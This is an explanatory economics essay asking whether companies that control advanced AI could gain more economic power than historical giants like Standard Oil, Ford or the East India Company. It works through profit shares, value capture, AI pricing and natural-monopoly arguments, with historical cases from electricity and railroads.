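# Could control of advanced AI concentrate economic power beyond historical precedent?

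## What would count as more economic power than any company has had

Whoever controls the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems might direct more of the economy than any railroad, oil trust, telephone company or internet platform ever did. Economists and AI researchers disagree about how likely this is. In *Extreme power concentration*, 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation focused on large global problems, argues that AI could take over many kinds of human work at once, leaving the few organisations with the best systems with most of the capacity to earn money and get things done. But it grants that the opposite could happen: laggards might catch up, the number of leading companies might grow, and competition might give ordinary customers access to increasingly capable models.

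The argument centres on frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available. The best known are Anthropic (maker of the Claude models), OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Google. Training is the one-off process in which computers use vast amounts of data to adjust a model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model performs well. Inference is running the finished model, which happens each time someone uses it. Training costs the same whether a model has ten users or a billion, while the cost of inference grows with use.

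### Economic power and its neighbours

Economic power is the ability to direct a large share of an economy's resources and to set terms that others must accept. People often confuse it with four other things.

Market power is narrower than economic power. A firm has market power when it can keep prices above cost, or quality below the competitive level, without losing its customers. The only pharmacy in a remote town has market power, even though it directs very little economic activity.

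Personal wealth is a claim on resources, which is different from control over them. Dario Amodei owns only a small stake in Anthropic, but he runs the company, which investors value at more than $1 trillion (The Economist, *Could AI's leading men become as powerful as Ford or Rockefeller?*, 2026). An heir with a larger fortune in index funds controls far fewer resources than he does.

A firm's power can extend well beyond the people, sales or assets used to measure its size. During the financial panic of 1907, when the United States had no central bank, the banker John Pierpont Morgan personally acted as one.

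Political power is the ability to make and enforce rules for everyone, and it doesn't require economic power. The Supreme Court used it in 1911 to order the breakup of Standard Oil, then the largest company in the United States. The two kinds of power can overlap, as when Andrew Mellon served as treasury secretary while still directing one of the country's largest groups of industrial companies.

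### The measures, and the record on each

No single number measures the ability to direct resources, so the usual stand-ins are revenue, profit, market value, workforce and the owner's fortune, each compared with the gross domestic product (GDP) or population of the time. American GDP in 2026 is a little over $30 trillion, and gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, is roughly $120 trillion. Present-day percentages based on these round figures are approximate.

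Revenue is the crudest of the five measures. GDP counts only the value added at each stage of production, whereas a retailer's sales include the cost of the goods it bought to resell, so dividing revenue by GDP overstates the company's share of the economy. Even so, 80,000 Hours estimates that no company earns as much as 1% of world output, and no country earns more than a quarter. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that Anthropic took in $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $4.6 billion in the whole of 2025. The world produced about $60 trillion over the same six months, so Anthropic's revenue was less than 0.03% of world output.

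Profit is a better guide to what a company can do at its own discretion, because it is what remains after the company has paid everyone else. *Companies gone wild* (2018), an analysis by The Economist that appeared in the Star Tribune, covered six giants that grew until governments moved against them: the East India Company, Standard Oil, U.S. Steel, IBM, AT&T and Microsoft. At their peaks, during or just before those confrontations, their yearly profits ranged from 0.08% to 0.54% of their home country's GDP, with a median of 0.24%. Apple, then earning $60 billion a year, stood at 0.28%. In today's American economy, 0.54% of GDP would be a little over $160 billion a year. The older figures are partly guesswork, since no official GDP statistics exist from before the First World War. Home GDP is also an awkward measure for firms that sell worldwide, because an oil exporter based in a small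 country would score far higher than any of the six without being more powerful in the world. Anthropic does not yet have a place on this scale, as it lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, much of it through a one-off charge.

Apple's market value is already about a sixth of American GDP, some four times the ratio for Standard Oil in 1900 or AT&T in 1960. Global Financial Data's *Two Centuries of American Leadership* values Standard Oil at $803 million in 1900, about 4% of an American GDP that economic historians put near $20 billion. AT&T's $23.9 billion in 1960 was also about 4% of GDP. Apple is now worth $5.1 trillion, Microsoft $3.8 trillion and Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, $3.6 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

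The ratio of a company's market value to GDP is a scaling device, not a share of anything, because market value is a stock and GDP is a yearly flow. A ratio four times Standard Oil's therefore does not mean that Apple has four times the economic power. Share prices also depend on guesses about profits far into the future, which can change quickly. Nvidia lost more than $400 billion of value within days in November 2026 after a scandal about its chief executive, as AFP reported in *Nvidia falls more than 6 per cent* (2026). Valuations can differ even at the same share price. When Anthropic's shares closed their first day of trading, 19 November 2026, at about $97, ABC News carried a valuation of $1.75 trillion, while Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, gave $1.3 trillion. The two figures must rest on different share counts, roughly 18 billion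 and 13 billion. Either way, investors priced a company with a tiny share of world revenue at 4% to 6% of American GDP, at or above Standard Oil's level in 1900, because they thought some version of the claim might be true.

Ford Motor Company employed about 0.15% of the American population in 1925. Amazon, with over a million American employees, employs about 0.3%, so a current company has passed the famous historical example on this measure too. But workforce is the measure most likely to become misleading because of AI. 80,000 Hours points out that the Manhattan Project needed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to operate. If AI systems can do that work, a company could undertake projects on the same scale with very few employees, and headcount would fall as power rose.

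The last measure is the owner's fortune. The Economist estimated in April 2026 that John D. Rockefeller's wealth peaked at around 1.5% of American GDP and Henry Ford's at well over 1%, and that Elon Musk may be richer still, depending on the calculation. That was before Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, went public in June and ended its first day worth $2.1 trillion.

The Economist combined these measures into a ranking of tycoons. Its journalists took 11 technological waves in America over the past 150 years, from railways to the internet, and for each picked the five people most responsible for controlling, distributing and popularising the technology. They scored each person on their companies' peak revenue, employment and market value, their personal wealth, and a subjective judgement of how firmly they controlled the firm, then scaled the figures to the GDP or population of the day. Ford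 came first. Rockefeller was richer, but Ford employed far more people, and his family owned the whole business after buying out the minority shareholders in 1919. Jeff Bezos of Amazon came fourth. Musk came eighth, mostly for cars and rockets, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta came eleventh, mostly for social media.

The three people whose power rests most directly on AI all ranked in the bottom half: Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI work. Their organisations have few workers, and none of the three has control like Ford's. OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman in November 2023, and Hassabis is not the most senior person at Google. The point about control seems right and important, because a company's power does not automatically belong to its chief executive. The point about workers is weaker, because a ranking that rewards large payrolls will be slow to reflect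 the power of an organisation whose work is done by software. The Economist acknowledges that AI is in its infancy and that its leaders may be many years from their peak.

### Chartered companies

European trading companies probably came closest to unlimited economic power, but a ranking of American industrialists leaves them out. From the seventeenth century, European states chartered these companies and gave them legal monopolies over whole regions. The best known, the British East India Company, went on to govern much of India, tax its inhabitants and keep its own army.

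The East India Company does not stand out on ordinary corporate measures. Its profit falls inside the range of 0.08% to 0.54% of home GDP. According to the Star Tribune analysis, it returned only about 10% on shareholders' capital at its peak, while Standard Oil's return rivalled those of the technology giants of 2018. The same analysis projected that Amazon's profits in 2027 would be twice as large, relative to world GDP, as the East India Company's in 1813. Yet no one would say that Amazon has twice the power over its customers that the company had over Bengal. The second half of the definition explains why. Amazon's customers and suppliers can refuse its terms, though they may lose something by it, whereas a peasant could not refuse a tax collector backed by soldiers.

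Among purely commercial companies, the most economic power any has had is roughly that of Standard Oil, Ford and AT&T. Among all companies, the East India Company had the most, and an AI developer could exceed every commercial record in this section and still fall well short of it. The East India Company had become a state in all but name, which arguably puts it in a different comparison but also makes it more relevant, because the most alarming forecasts about AI have companies turning into something like states. Even so, its power had a limit. Parliament had granted its monopoly on trade with India and took it away in 1813.

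### A century of rising concentration

If the largest companies had been gaining on the rest of the economy for generations, a record-breaking AI developer would only continue the trend. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) provides the most thorough evidence. It estimates the largest corporations' shares from digitised tables in which the American tax authority had grouped corporations by size since 1918. Between 1931 and 2018, the top 1% of corporations increased their share of all corporate assets from 70% to 97%, while the share held by the top 0.1% rose from 47% in the early 1930s to 88%. By sales, the share of the top 1% rose from 60% in 1959 to 80% in 2018. Most of the increase in concentration came before the 1970s in manufacturing and mining, and later in services and retail.

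People living through this concentration repeatedly thought it was new. In a shorter account of their work, Kwon, Zimmermann and Ma note that Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means found that the 200 largest non-banking corporations held 49.2% of non-banking corporate assets in 1930. Berle and Means reported this in a chapter called "Concentration of Economic Power". In 1929, an American committee on economic change had written that "each generation believes itself to be on the verge of a new economic era".

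The trend is real, but it describes the weight of big firms as a group. The United States had about 5.8 million corporations in 2010, so the top 0.1% was nearly 6,000 companies. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that studies of the very largest firms, such as the top 20, tend to find weaker trends. They also draw no conclusions about market power, which can rise or fall as concentration grows, and they find no long-run trend in profit as a share of sales. The single largest company's share of the stock market may even have fallen. In a table from Global Financial Data, the most valuable American company made up 9% of the market in 1900 (Standard Oil), 7% in 1940 (AT&T), 5% in 1970 (IBM) and under 3% in 2017 (Apple). The Bank of the United States made up 86% in 1791, when the market had only four companies.

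An AI developer far larger than every other firm would thus be a break with the past century. The economists leave open whether AI will cause such a break. They mention suggestions that generative AI could make very large enterprises easier to manage or strengthen winner-take-all effects, but also the possibility that technology will eventually make decentralised coordination efficient.

### Three strengths of the claim and four premises

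"More economic power than any company has had" can mean things that differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

The weakest form of the claim is that an AI developer would break the corporate record, for example by earning a yearly profit above about 0.54% of its home country's GDP, with control as tight as Ford's. This would be remarkable, but it would not require new economics. Apple's 2018 profit was about half that share of US GDP.

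A stronger claim is that one company takes several per cent of gross world product. Three per cent would be about $3.6 trillion a year, more than a hundred times Anthropic's annualized revenue in the first half of 2026. That revenue was about seven times the average rate for 2025, and two or three more increases of the same size would close the gap. No company has kept up such growth once its sales reached the hundreds of billions, which is a reason to doubt the extrapolation but a poor reason to call the outcome impossible.

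The extreme claim is that one company would produce more than the rest of the world combined, which means more than half of gross world product. The largest national economy produces about a quarter. No company in history, including the East India Company, has produced such a large share.

Each version rests on the same four premises, though it asks more or less of them:

1. The value that AI creates is enormous.
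2. The developer keeps much of that value, instead of passing it to users through low prices or to suppliers through high costs.
3. One developer stays ahead of the others.
4. No state or rival takes the resulting power away.

The first three premises multiply, so moderate doubts about each compound. Suppose AI raised world output by 20%, developers as a group kept a tenth of the gain as profit, and the leading developer got half of that profit. The leader's profit would be 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.50, or 1% of gross world product before the gain. At today's size that is $1.2 trillion a year, about seven times the old profit record but still short of several per cent of gross world product. To reach 4%, either AI would have to add 80% to world output or developers would have to keep 40% of the gain. These inputs are only illustrative. People who expect extreme concentration and people who expect users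 to get most of the benefit can agree that AI is very valuable and disagree only about the second and third premises, which are how much of the gain developers keep and how much of that profit goes to the leader.

The multiplication does not work well for the extreme claim. A company that sells AI to others earns only part of what its customers produce. To outproduce all of them, it would have to keep its best systems for itself and use them to run laboratories, factories and mines.

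The fourth premise, unlike the others, concerns politics. The Economist chose the six giants in the profit comparison because governments had acted against them, so they are little evidence of how often giants escape such action. The outcomes also varied. Standard Oil was broken up, but U.S. Steel and Microsoft stayed whole.

Whether any of this would be bad for the public depends on what the public wants from AI, which is broadly three things: a share of the income, access to the systems, and a say in how companies build and use them. People can have some of these without the others. Ford paid its workers five dollars a day, which gave them some of the company's income and let them buy the cars they made, but they had no say because the Ford family owned the whole company. In the spring of 2026, more than 900 million people were using ChatGPT each week, but using it gave them neither a share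 of OpenAI's income nor a vote on what the company does next.

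## How much of a technology's value its owner keeps

The second premise is that developers keep much of the value AI creates. The share of a technology's total benefit that its owner keeps as profit is called value capture. A company can profit very little from owning a technology that is enormously valuable to the world.

### How the benefit divides

Suppose a small business would pay up to $100 for a contract review, and an AI developer charges $30 for its system to do it. The developer pays $20 of that to the companies that supply its chips, data centres and electricity, and those suppliers spend $10 providing them. The job creates $90 of benefit, which is the $100 it is worth to the business minus the $10 of resources used. The business gets $70 of this as consumer surplus, the difference between the most it would have paid and the price. The suppliers and the developer get $10 each.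 The developer therefore captures 11% of the benefit, and it still has to recover the cost of training from its $10.

Competition shifts more of the value to users. If a rival offers an equally good review for $22, the developer has to charge about the same. The business's surplus rises to $78 and the developer's profit falls to $2, while the suppliers keep their $10 unless they face rivals too. The lower price also attracts customers who would not have paid $30, so the total benefit grows.

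Price discrimination, charging customers different prices for the same thing, gives the owner a larger share of a technology's value. Suppose three customers would pay at most $60, $50 and $25 for a service that costs $20 per customer to provide. The most profitable single price is $50, which earns the owner a $30 profit from each of the first two customers. The first customer keeps $10 of surplus and the third goes without. An owner who knew what each customer would pay could charge $60, $50 and $25, making a total profit of $75 and leaving the customers no surplus. But the third customer would now get the service, so price discrimination can widen access to a technology while shrinking the public's share of the gains.

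Regulation can raise or lower the share of a technology's value that its owner keeps. A price cap close to cost lowers it, as competition would. If the regulator also shuts out rivals and sets the cap too high, the owner keeps more than it would in an open market. A cap set too low leads the owner to stop investing.

### Nordhaus's two per cent

The best-known estimate of how much value innovators capture comes from *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, a 2004 paper by the Yale economist William Nordhaus. Schumpeterian profits are what a firm earns from innovating, beyond the ordinary return on its capital. Economists at the time wanted to know whether rapid progress in computers and the internet would raise the profits of the firms responsible equally fast, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

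Nordhaus used national statistics on American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001, rather than adding up the profits from individual inventions. When an innovation lowers the cost of producing something and the innovator keeps part of the saving, prices fall less than costs and profits rise. From the way profits moved with productivity, Nordhaus estimated that innovators at first keep about 7% of the saving. He judged that their share then shrinks by about 20% a year as rivals copy the innovation and patents run out.

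Over an innovation's whole life, the innovator's share is much smaller than the initial 7%. Suppose an innovation saves society $1 a year forever, and future sums are discounted at 9% a year. The savings are worth $1/0.09 today, or about $11.10. The innovator's part starts at 7 cents a year and shrinks by 20% a year, so after discounting it is worth $0.07/(0.09 + 0.20), or about 24 cents. That is 2.2% of the total, which matches Nordhaus's estimate. If nobody could ever copy the innovation, the innovator's share would stay at 7%.

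Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, extended the analysis to major industries and again found that producers captured only a tiny fraction of the benefits. The alchemist in the title learns to make gold and expects to get rich, forgetting that gold will then be cheap. Nordhaus thought that investors in internet stocks had made this mistake in the 1990s. Investors who value Anthropic at more than $1 trillion could be making the same mistake.

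The 2% average is a poor guide to how much the largest winners keep. It covers all productivity growth, including growth from ideas nobody owned, such as better ways to organise a warehouse. It also mixes failures with successes. If the owners of 100 equally valuable innovations keep 2.2% of the value on average, one owner could keep 40% while the other 99 average 1.8%.

A small share of a very large benefit can still be a record profit. Suppose again that AI raises world output by 20% and that the leading developer gets half of all developers' profit. If developers as a group keep 2.2% of the gain, instead of the tenth assumed earlier, the leader earns about 0.2% of gross world product. That is roughly $260 billion a year at today's size, more than the corporate profit record of about $160 billion in today's terms. So although Nordhaus's estimate is a strong reason to doubt that one developer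 will take several per cent of world output, it is only a weak reason to doubt that one will become the most profitable company ever.

### Electricity

Electricity changed almost every industry, and for most of the twentieth century Americans bought it from local monopolies. Its owners should have been at least as able as those of any other technology to keep a large share of the value it created.

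Samuel Insull, a former secretary to Thomas Edison, built the largest of the early electricity businesses from Chicago. Power stations are expensive to build, and one that only lights homes in the evening sits idle most of the day. Insull looked for customers who used power at other hours, such as factories and streetcars. He also bought ever larger steam turbines, which produced each unit of electricity more cheaply. Both strategies gave him a reason to cut rates, because lower rates brought in more customers and spread fixed costs over more sales.

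The approach worked even in the countryside north of Chicago, where many in the industry expected it to fail. According to MasterResource, a free-market energy blog, Insull's new lines in Lake County doubled the fixed cost of each kilowatt-hour. Rates still fell because fuel costs dropped, people used more electricity, and customers' demand peaked at different times. Nationally, households paid about 16 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1902 and about 6 cents in 1930, even though consumer prices overall roughly doubled.

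Insull wanted state governments to regulate him. He thought electricity was a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more. The historian McDonald writes in *Samuel Insull and the Movement for State Utility Regulatory Commissions* that Insull shocked his contemporaries by concluding that such a monopoly should accept public control of its rates. His motives were partly defensive. The Institute for Energy Research, a free-market advocacy group, sees state regulation as Insull's compromise to keep cities from taking over the business. Regulation also kept out competitors. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, this allowed utilities to grow larger and sell at lower prices.

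By the end of the 1910s, most states had set up utility commissions, which let each company charge enough to cover its costs and earn a fair return on its capital. Customers may not have gained from this. The economist Gregg Jarrell estimated in 1978 that state regulation was associated with a 25% increase in average prices and a 40% increase in profits. If Jarrell was right, better technology and growing sales brought prices down, and early regulation slowed the fall.

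Insull's power grew much faster than his companies' share of the benefits, because he controlled them through layers of holding companies, which exist to own shares in other companies. Suppose voting shares supply half of a company's funds, bonds and non-voting shares supply the rest, and half of the voting shares are enough for control. Each dollar then controls four dollars in the company below, and $64 after three layers. According to EBSCO, Insull was a director of 85 corporations and his utilities empire came to more than $4 billion, which was about 4% of American GDP in 1929. In PBS's *Interview with Loyola University Professor Harold Platt for Program Two*, the historian says that Insull's companies apparently controlled about an eighth of the country's electricity.

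Holding companies also offered a way around the limits on rates. They sold engineering, management and financial services to the utilities they owned, and the utilities counted the fees as costs that customers had to cover. State commissions had little authority over a parent company in another state. In a February 1931 debate with the professor James Bonbright about regulating holding companies, Insull's brother Martin pointed to how modest the average electric bill was (*Martin Insull's 1931 PUF article*, Public Utilities Fortnightly). The bills were fair evidence of how the benefits of electricity had been divided so far, but they might have been lower still without the fees.

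Insull's empire collapsed during the Depression, when the layers of holding companies that had multiplied his control also multiplied his losses. EBSCO's *Insull Utilities Trusts collapse* describes falling revenue from electricity and passenger rail, then a chain of failures after the Chicago Rapid Transit Company went bankrupt in 1932. In 1935 Congress passed the Public Utility Holding Company Act, which put holding companies under federal supervision and made the largest ones shrink to connected regional systems. The legal history *From Insull to Enron* (2005) describes what remained as a regime of state-regulated utilities.

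The American electricity industry's sales were about $2 billion in 1929, or 2% of GDP, and only part of that was profit. By then, factories had replaced a central steam engine and its belts with a motor on each machine, which let them arrange the machines in the order the work required. Households got electric light, refrigerators and washing machines. *The History and Evolution of the U.S. Electricity Industry* (Tuttle, Gülen et al., 2016) associates reliable and affordable electricity with higher productivity and a better quality of life. These gains can't be valued exactly, but by any plausible estimate the utilities kept only a small share of them.

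Utilities were monopolies, but they faced limits on what they could charge because a factory could run its own steam engine and a city could build its own power station. Customers with an alternative can keep some of the benefit even when only one company offers to sell to them.

### Falling prices for AI

AI prices have fallen much faster than electricity prices did. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* tracks the price of using language models over the internet. Its index is adjusted for quality, so a better model at the same price counts as a price cut. The index fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or by about half each year.

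Individual products show the same pattern. In 2025, OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for o3 and $1.25 for its more capable successor, GPT-5 (Goldstein and Salib, 2026, *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*).

Cheaper tokens do not always make work cheaper, though. The OECD warns that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, use far more tokens per task than earlier systems did. If the price per token falls by 80% and a task takes ten times as many tokens, the cost of the task doubles. The customer may still be better off, since an agent that fixes a software bug does more than a chatbot that suggests where the bug might be. But the price index alone doesn't measure how much the customer gains.

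Developers' financial accounts are better evidence of how much value they keep than falling prices are. If a developer's price falls by 80% while its cost of inference falls by 90%, its margin widens even though customers pay less.

### Who is making money from AI

Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17 billion in the third, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Over the same period, it went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. Excluding stock-based pay and charges for a programme that matches employees' donations, its profit was 15% of revenue, down from 19%.

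Much of the rest went to suppliers. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that the company spent $34.5 billion in the first nine months of the year, more than half of it on computing and infrastructure. Anthropic blamed the third-quarter loss partly on $5 billion of short-term computing contracts, which cost much more than its long-term ones. It has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, with half due by the end of 2030. Long contracts should lower the cost of each unit of computing, but Anthropic will owe the money whether or not its revenue keeps growing.

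Customers have also gained somewhat from price cuts. Nolan notes that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is less than 4% of the quarter's revenue, so competition was lowering prices but had not yet forced them down to cost.

OpenAI is much further from profit. Its revenue rose almost 50% in the third quarter to $10 billion, as The Information first reported in *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, puts the adjusted operating loss at $10.9 billion, so OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in. Its revenue was $3.7 billion in 2024, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026), and had reached an annual rate of about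 $50 billion by the end of September 2026. OpenAI's revenue figures are not fully comparable with Anthropic's, because Anthropic counts all its sales through cloud companies, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them.

Developers could still keep much of the value later, despite these losses. Goldstein and Salib expect thin margins in the long run, but they think current losses come mostly from heavy investment in research and growth, not from earlier models failing to pay off. A company can lose money for years while it builds a very profitable position. So far, though, the accounts show that developers as a group are not keeping much.

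Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Its profit was more than twice the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. Its gross margin was about 75%, so products it sold for $100 cost about $25 to produce. About 93% of its revenue came from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), and the company expected revenue of about $130 billion in the following quarter.

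At that quarter's rate, Nvidia would earn about $260 billion a year. This is more than 0.8% of American GDP, well above the 0.54% that was the highest among the six historical giants. By this measure AI has already produced a company that breaks the record, though Nvidia is not a frontier developer.

Some of Nvidia's profit comes from spending on expected demand rather than from the value that users get from AI. Its customers are building data centres to meet that demand, and many of them pay with investors' money or with profits from older businesses. If the demand doesn't appear, Nvidia will have captured part of the investors' wealth and very little value from AI. Its margin also gives customers a strong reason to find other suppliers. The OECD cites an estimate that Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processing units, the main type of AI chip, in 2023. Goldstein and Salib point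 out that Google, AMD and Intel are trying to take some of that business, but they don't predict who will win.

### Four companies with $10 trillion each

Goldstein and Salib describe a future in which AI companies are enormous but keep almost none of the value of their technology. World output grows by 10% a year, a rate that China and South Korea have reached in recent decades, and is $672 trillion in 2045. Four AI companies have automated about 6% of the economy, and each has revenue of $10 trillion a year. Fierce competition keeps their prices just above the cost of energy and computing. Their profit margin is 1%, similar to that of an American grocery chain, so each makes $100 billion a year in profit.

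Each company's revenue would be about 1.5% of world output, more than any company has today. Its profit would be only 0.015% of world output, a smaller share than Google earns now. Goldstein and Salib think wealth might be less unequal in such a world than it is today, because the investors who paid for AI would get poor returns while everyone else got most of the benefit.

The result depends heavily on the 1% figure. Anthropic's adjusted margin is already 15%, and a company with few serious rivals might keep 30%. The last column of the table assumes that a company's home country still produces a quarter of the world's output, as the United States does now.

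| Profit margin | Profit per company | Share of world output | Share of home GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 billion | 0.015% | 0.06% |
| 15% | $1.5 trillion | 0.22% | 0.9% |
| 30% | $3 trillion | 0.45% | 1.8% |

At a 1% profit margin, each company would earn less relative to its home economy than any of the six historical giants did. At about 9%, each would match the highest of the six on that measure, and at 30% each would exceed it more than threefold.

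The choice of measure matters as much as the margin. Revenue stays at 1.5% of world output in every row, and a company that spends nearly $10 trillion a year decides where data centres go, which suppliers grow and what kinds of systems people can buy. Goldstein and Salib themselves call the four companies immensely powerful. However, the competition that holds the margin at 1% would also limit those decisions, because a company that paid extra to favour a supplier, or imposed terms its customers disliked, would soon lose business to the other three.

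Thin margins for developers also don't guarantee that users get the benefit. The four companies would together spend $39.6 trillion a year. If half of that went to a chip supplier with Nvidia's current net margin of 56%, the supplier would earn about $11 trillion, or 1.7% of world output. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge this possibility and say a few companies already have large shares of the markets for chip manufacturing and chipmaking machines.

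### Pricing AI against wages

Goldstein and Salib assume that competition ties the price of AI to the cost of running it. One reply is that when AI is sold as a substitute for labour, buyers compare its price with the wage of the person who would otherwise do the work, rather than with its running cost.

Suppose an employee costs a company $100,000 a year and an AI system can do the same job for $10,000 worth of computing. If the developer charged $70,000, the employer would save $30,000 and the developer would make $60,000, a margin of 86%. Developers could also price by the finished job instead of by the token, which would let them charge more for a legal brief than for a school essay that took the same amount of computing. This price discrimination would move value from users to developers.

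Labour income is roughly half of world output. A developer that kept a tenth of that income as profit would have about 5% of gross world product, which is large enough to matter for the stronger forms of the claim.

But the wage only sets a ceiling on the price. If a second developer has an equally good system, it can offer to do the job for $60,000, the first can offer $50,000, and they can keep undercutting each other until the price is not far above $10,000. The cost of running their own steam engines similarly limited what factories would pay for electricity, and rates ended up far below that limit. The ceiling may also fall. If AI replaces enough workers in an occupation, those who remain will accept lower pay, and an AI system that competes with them will have to be cheaper too.

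A developer can therefore set its prices by the wages of the workers it replaces only for tasks that rivals' systems can't yet do. Goldstein and Salib similarly argue that a developer can charge monopoly prices only for what its best model can do and free open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can't. A developer with a six-month lead could charge close to a lawyer's fee for legal work that no other system can handle, but only for about six months.

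## Whether one developer can serve the market most cheaply

Rivals can push down the price of AI only if the market can support more than one developer. In a natural monopoly, which Samuel Insull believed electricity to be, a second firm has to duplicate expensive equipment, and competition tends to end when one firm goes bankrupt or buys the other. If AI is a natural monopoly, the leading developer could end up as the only one without doing anything unfair, and the thin profit margins that Goldstein and Salib describe would not last.

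### Why high fixed costs are not enough

Let C(Q) be the cost to a single firm of producing a quantity Q. The market is a natural monopoly if, however two firms divide production between them,

C(Q1 + Q2) < C(Q1) + C(Q2)

Economists call costs of this kind subadditive. Suppose that training a model costs $10 billion and running it costs $1 per task. One developer could perform 20 billion tasks for $30 billion. Two developers performing 10 billion each would spend $20 billion each, or $40 billion together, because both have to train a model.

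The result changes if the single developer runs out of capacity. Suppose its data centres can handle only 10 billion tasks, and it has to rent computers at short notice for the rest at $2.50 per task. It then spends $10 billion on training, $10 billion on the first half of the tasks and $25 billion on the second half, for a total of $45 billion. Two developers with their own data centres could still do the work for $40 billion. Goldstein and Salib make the same point about a factory for ping-pong balls. Once the factory is full, a newcomer may be able to build the next one more cheaply than the owner of the first. They note that airlines and power plants also have high fixed costs and low running costs, but turned out not to be natural monopolies.

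Anthropic had this problem in the third quarter of 2026, when it rented computing on expensive short-term contracts, so its newest customers cost more to serve than its existing ones. The problem should ease as long-term contracts replace these, and the saving from training only one model will then matter more.

The definition is also met however small the saving is. If customers wanted 200 billion tasks and capacity were not a constraint, one developer could perform them for $210 billion and two could do so for $220 billion. Costs would still be subadditive, but the second developer would add less than 5% to the bill, and many customers would gladly pay that for a choice. McNish (2026) calls natural monopoly, as textbooks now define it, a "unicorn" that exists only in theory, and proposes a five-part test to replace the definition. For AI, the size of the saving depends on how large training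 costs are compared with the whole market and whether a rival has to pay them in full.

### Why a bigger market may not hold more firms

So far, this section has assumed that training costs a fixed $10 billion. In practice, developers choose how much to spend, and they spend more to make their models better than their rivals'. The economist John Sutton analyzed the effects of such choices in his 1991 book *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*. A sunk cost is one that a firm can't recover by leaving the market. It is exogenous if technology determines it, like the cost of the smallest workable salt plant, and endogenous if firms choose it to attract customers, like spending on advertising or research.

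A simple model shows why the difference matters. Suppose customers spend a total of S a year on a product, and N identical firms each decide how much of it to supply. Under standard assumptions, each firm earns S/N² before paying its sunk costs. Profit falls with the square of N because additional firms both divide the sales further and reduce margins. Firms enter until this profit just covers each firm's yearly sunk cost, F, so the market supports √(S/F) firms.

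| Customers' yearly spending | Yearly sunk cost per firm | Firms the market can hold |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $1 billion | 10 |
| $400 billion | $1 billion | 20 |
| $400 billion | $4 billion | 10 |
| $400 billion | $16 billion | 5 |

If sunk costs stay the same, a market four times as large supports twice as many firms. But a larger market increases the reward for having the best product. If every firm responds by spending four times as much on quality, the number of firms doesn't grow. If spending rises faster than the market, some firms have to leave.

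Sutton tested the theory on 20 food and drink industries in six countries. In industries that advertised little, such as salt and sugar, larger national markets could be much less concentrated. In heavily advertised industries, a few firms held large shares even in the largest countries. The theory also allows for small firms that sell to customers who care more about price than quality. A market can therefore have dozens of firms while only a few compete for the customers who care most about quality.

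### The railroads

American railroads fit the definition of natural monopoly better than most industries. A company had to buy land, lay track and build bridges before it could carry anything, but each extra carload after that cost very little. One line between two towns could often carry all the traffic.

Investors often built two or more lines anyway. A railroad with empty cars gained by accepting any rate that covered the fuel and labour for one more load, even if almost nothing was left to pay for the track. Its competitors then had to match the rate, and no railroad could repay its debts at such prices. During a rate war between the Santa Fe and the Southern Pacific, the fare from the Missouri River to southern California fell from $125 to $1, where it stayed for a day in March 1887.

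Railroads tried to stop these wars by pooling their revenue. The Iowa Pool, which began in 1870, included three railroads between Chicago and Omaha. Each kept about half of its receipts to cover running costs, and the three split the rest equally, so none gained much by taking the others' customers. But courts would not enforce pools, and members often cheated by giving large shippers secret rebates.

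A railroad could charge more where it had no competitor to make up for low rates elsewhere. A town with one line might pay more for a short journey than a city with several lines paid for a longer one along the same track. Standard Oil and other large shippers negotiated discounts that small businesses couldn't get.

Congress responded with the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, which required reasonable rates, restricted discrimination and banned pools. It also created the Interstate Commerce Commission, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1897 that the commission had no power to set rates. Railroads that could no longer pool had a stronger reason to merge. By the early 1900s, seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the country's railroad mileage, according to Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*. The Hepburn Act of 1906 gave the commission the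 power to set maximum rates.

Trucks later competed with railroads more effectively than other railroads had. Because trucks ran on public roads, a haulier could enter the business with a single vehicle and didn't need to build track. Goldstein and Salib quote an economics textbook that dates the erosion of the railroads' cost advantage to the arrival of trucking in the 1920s. Railroads carried about three-quarters of American intercity freight at the end of that decade and less than 40% by 1980. Regulation continued after the conditions that had justified it were gone. Congress put trucks under the commission that regulated railroads in 1935 and did not deregulate most railroad rates until 1980.

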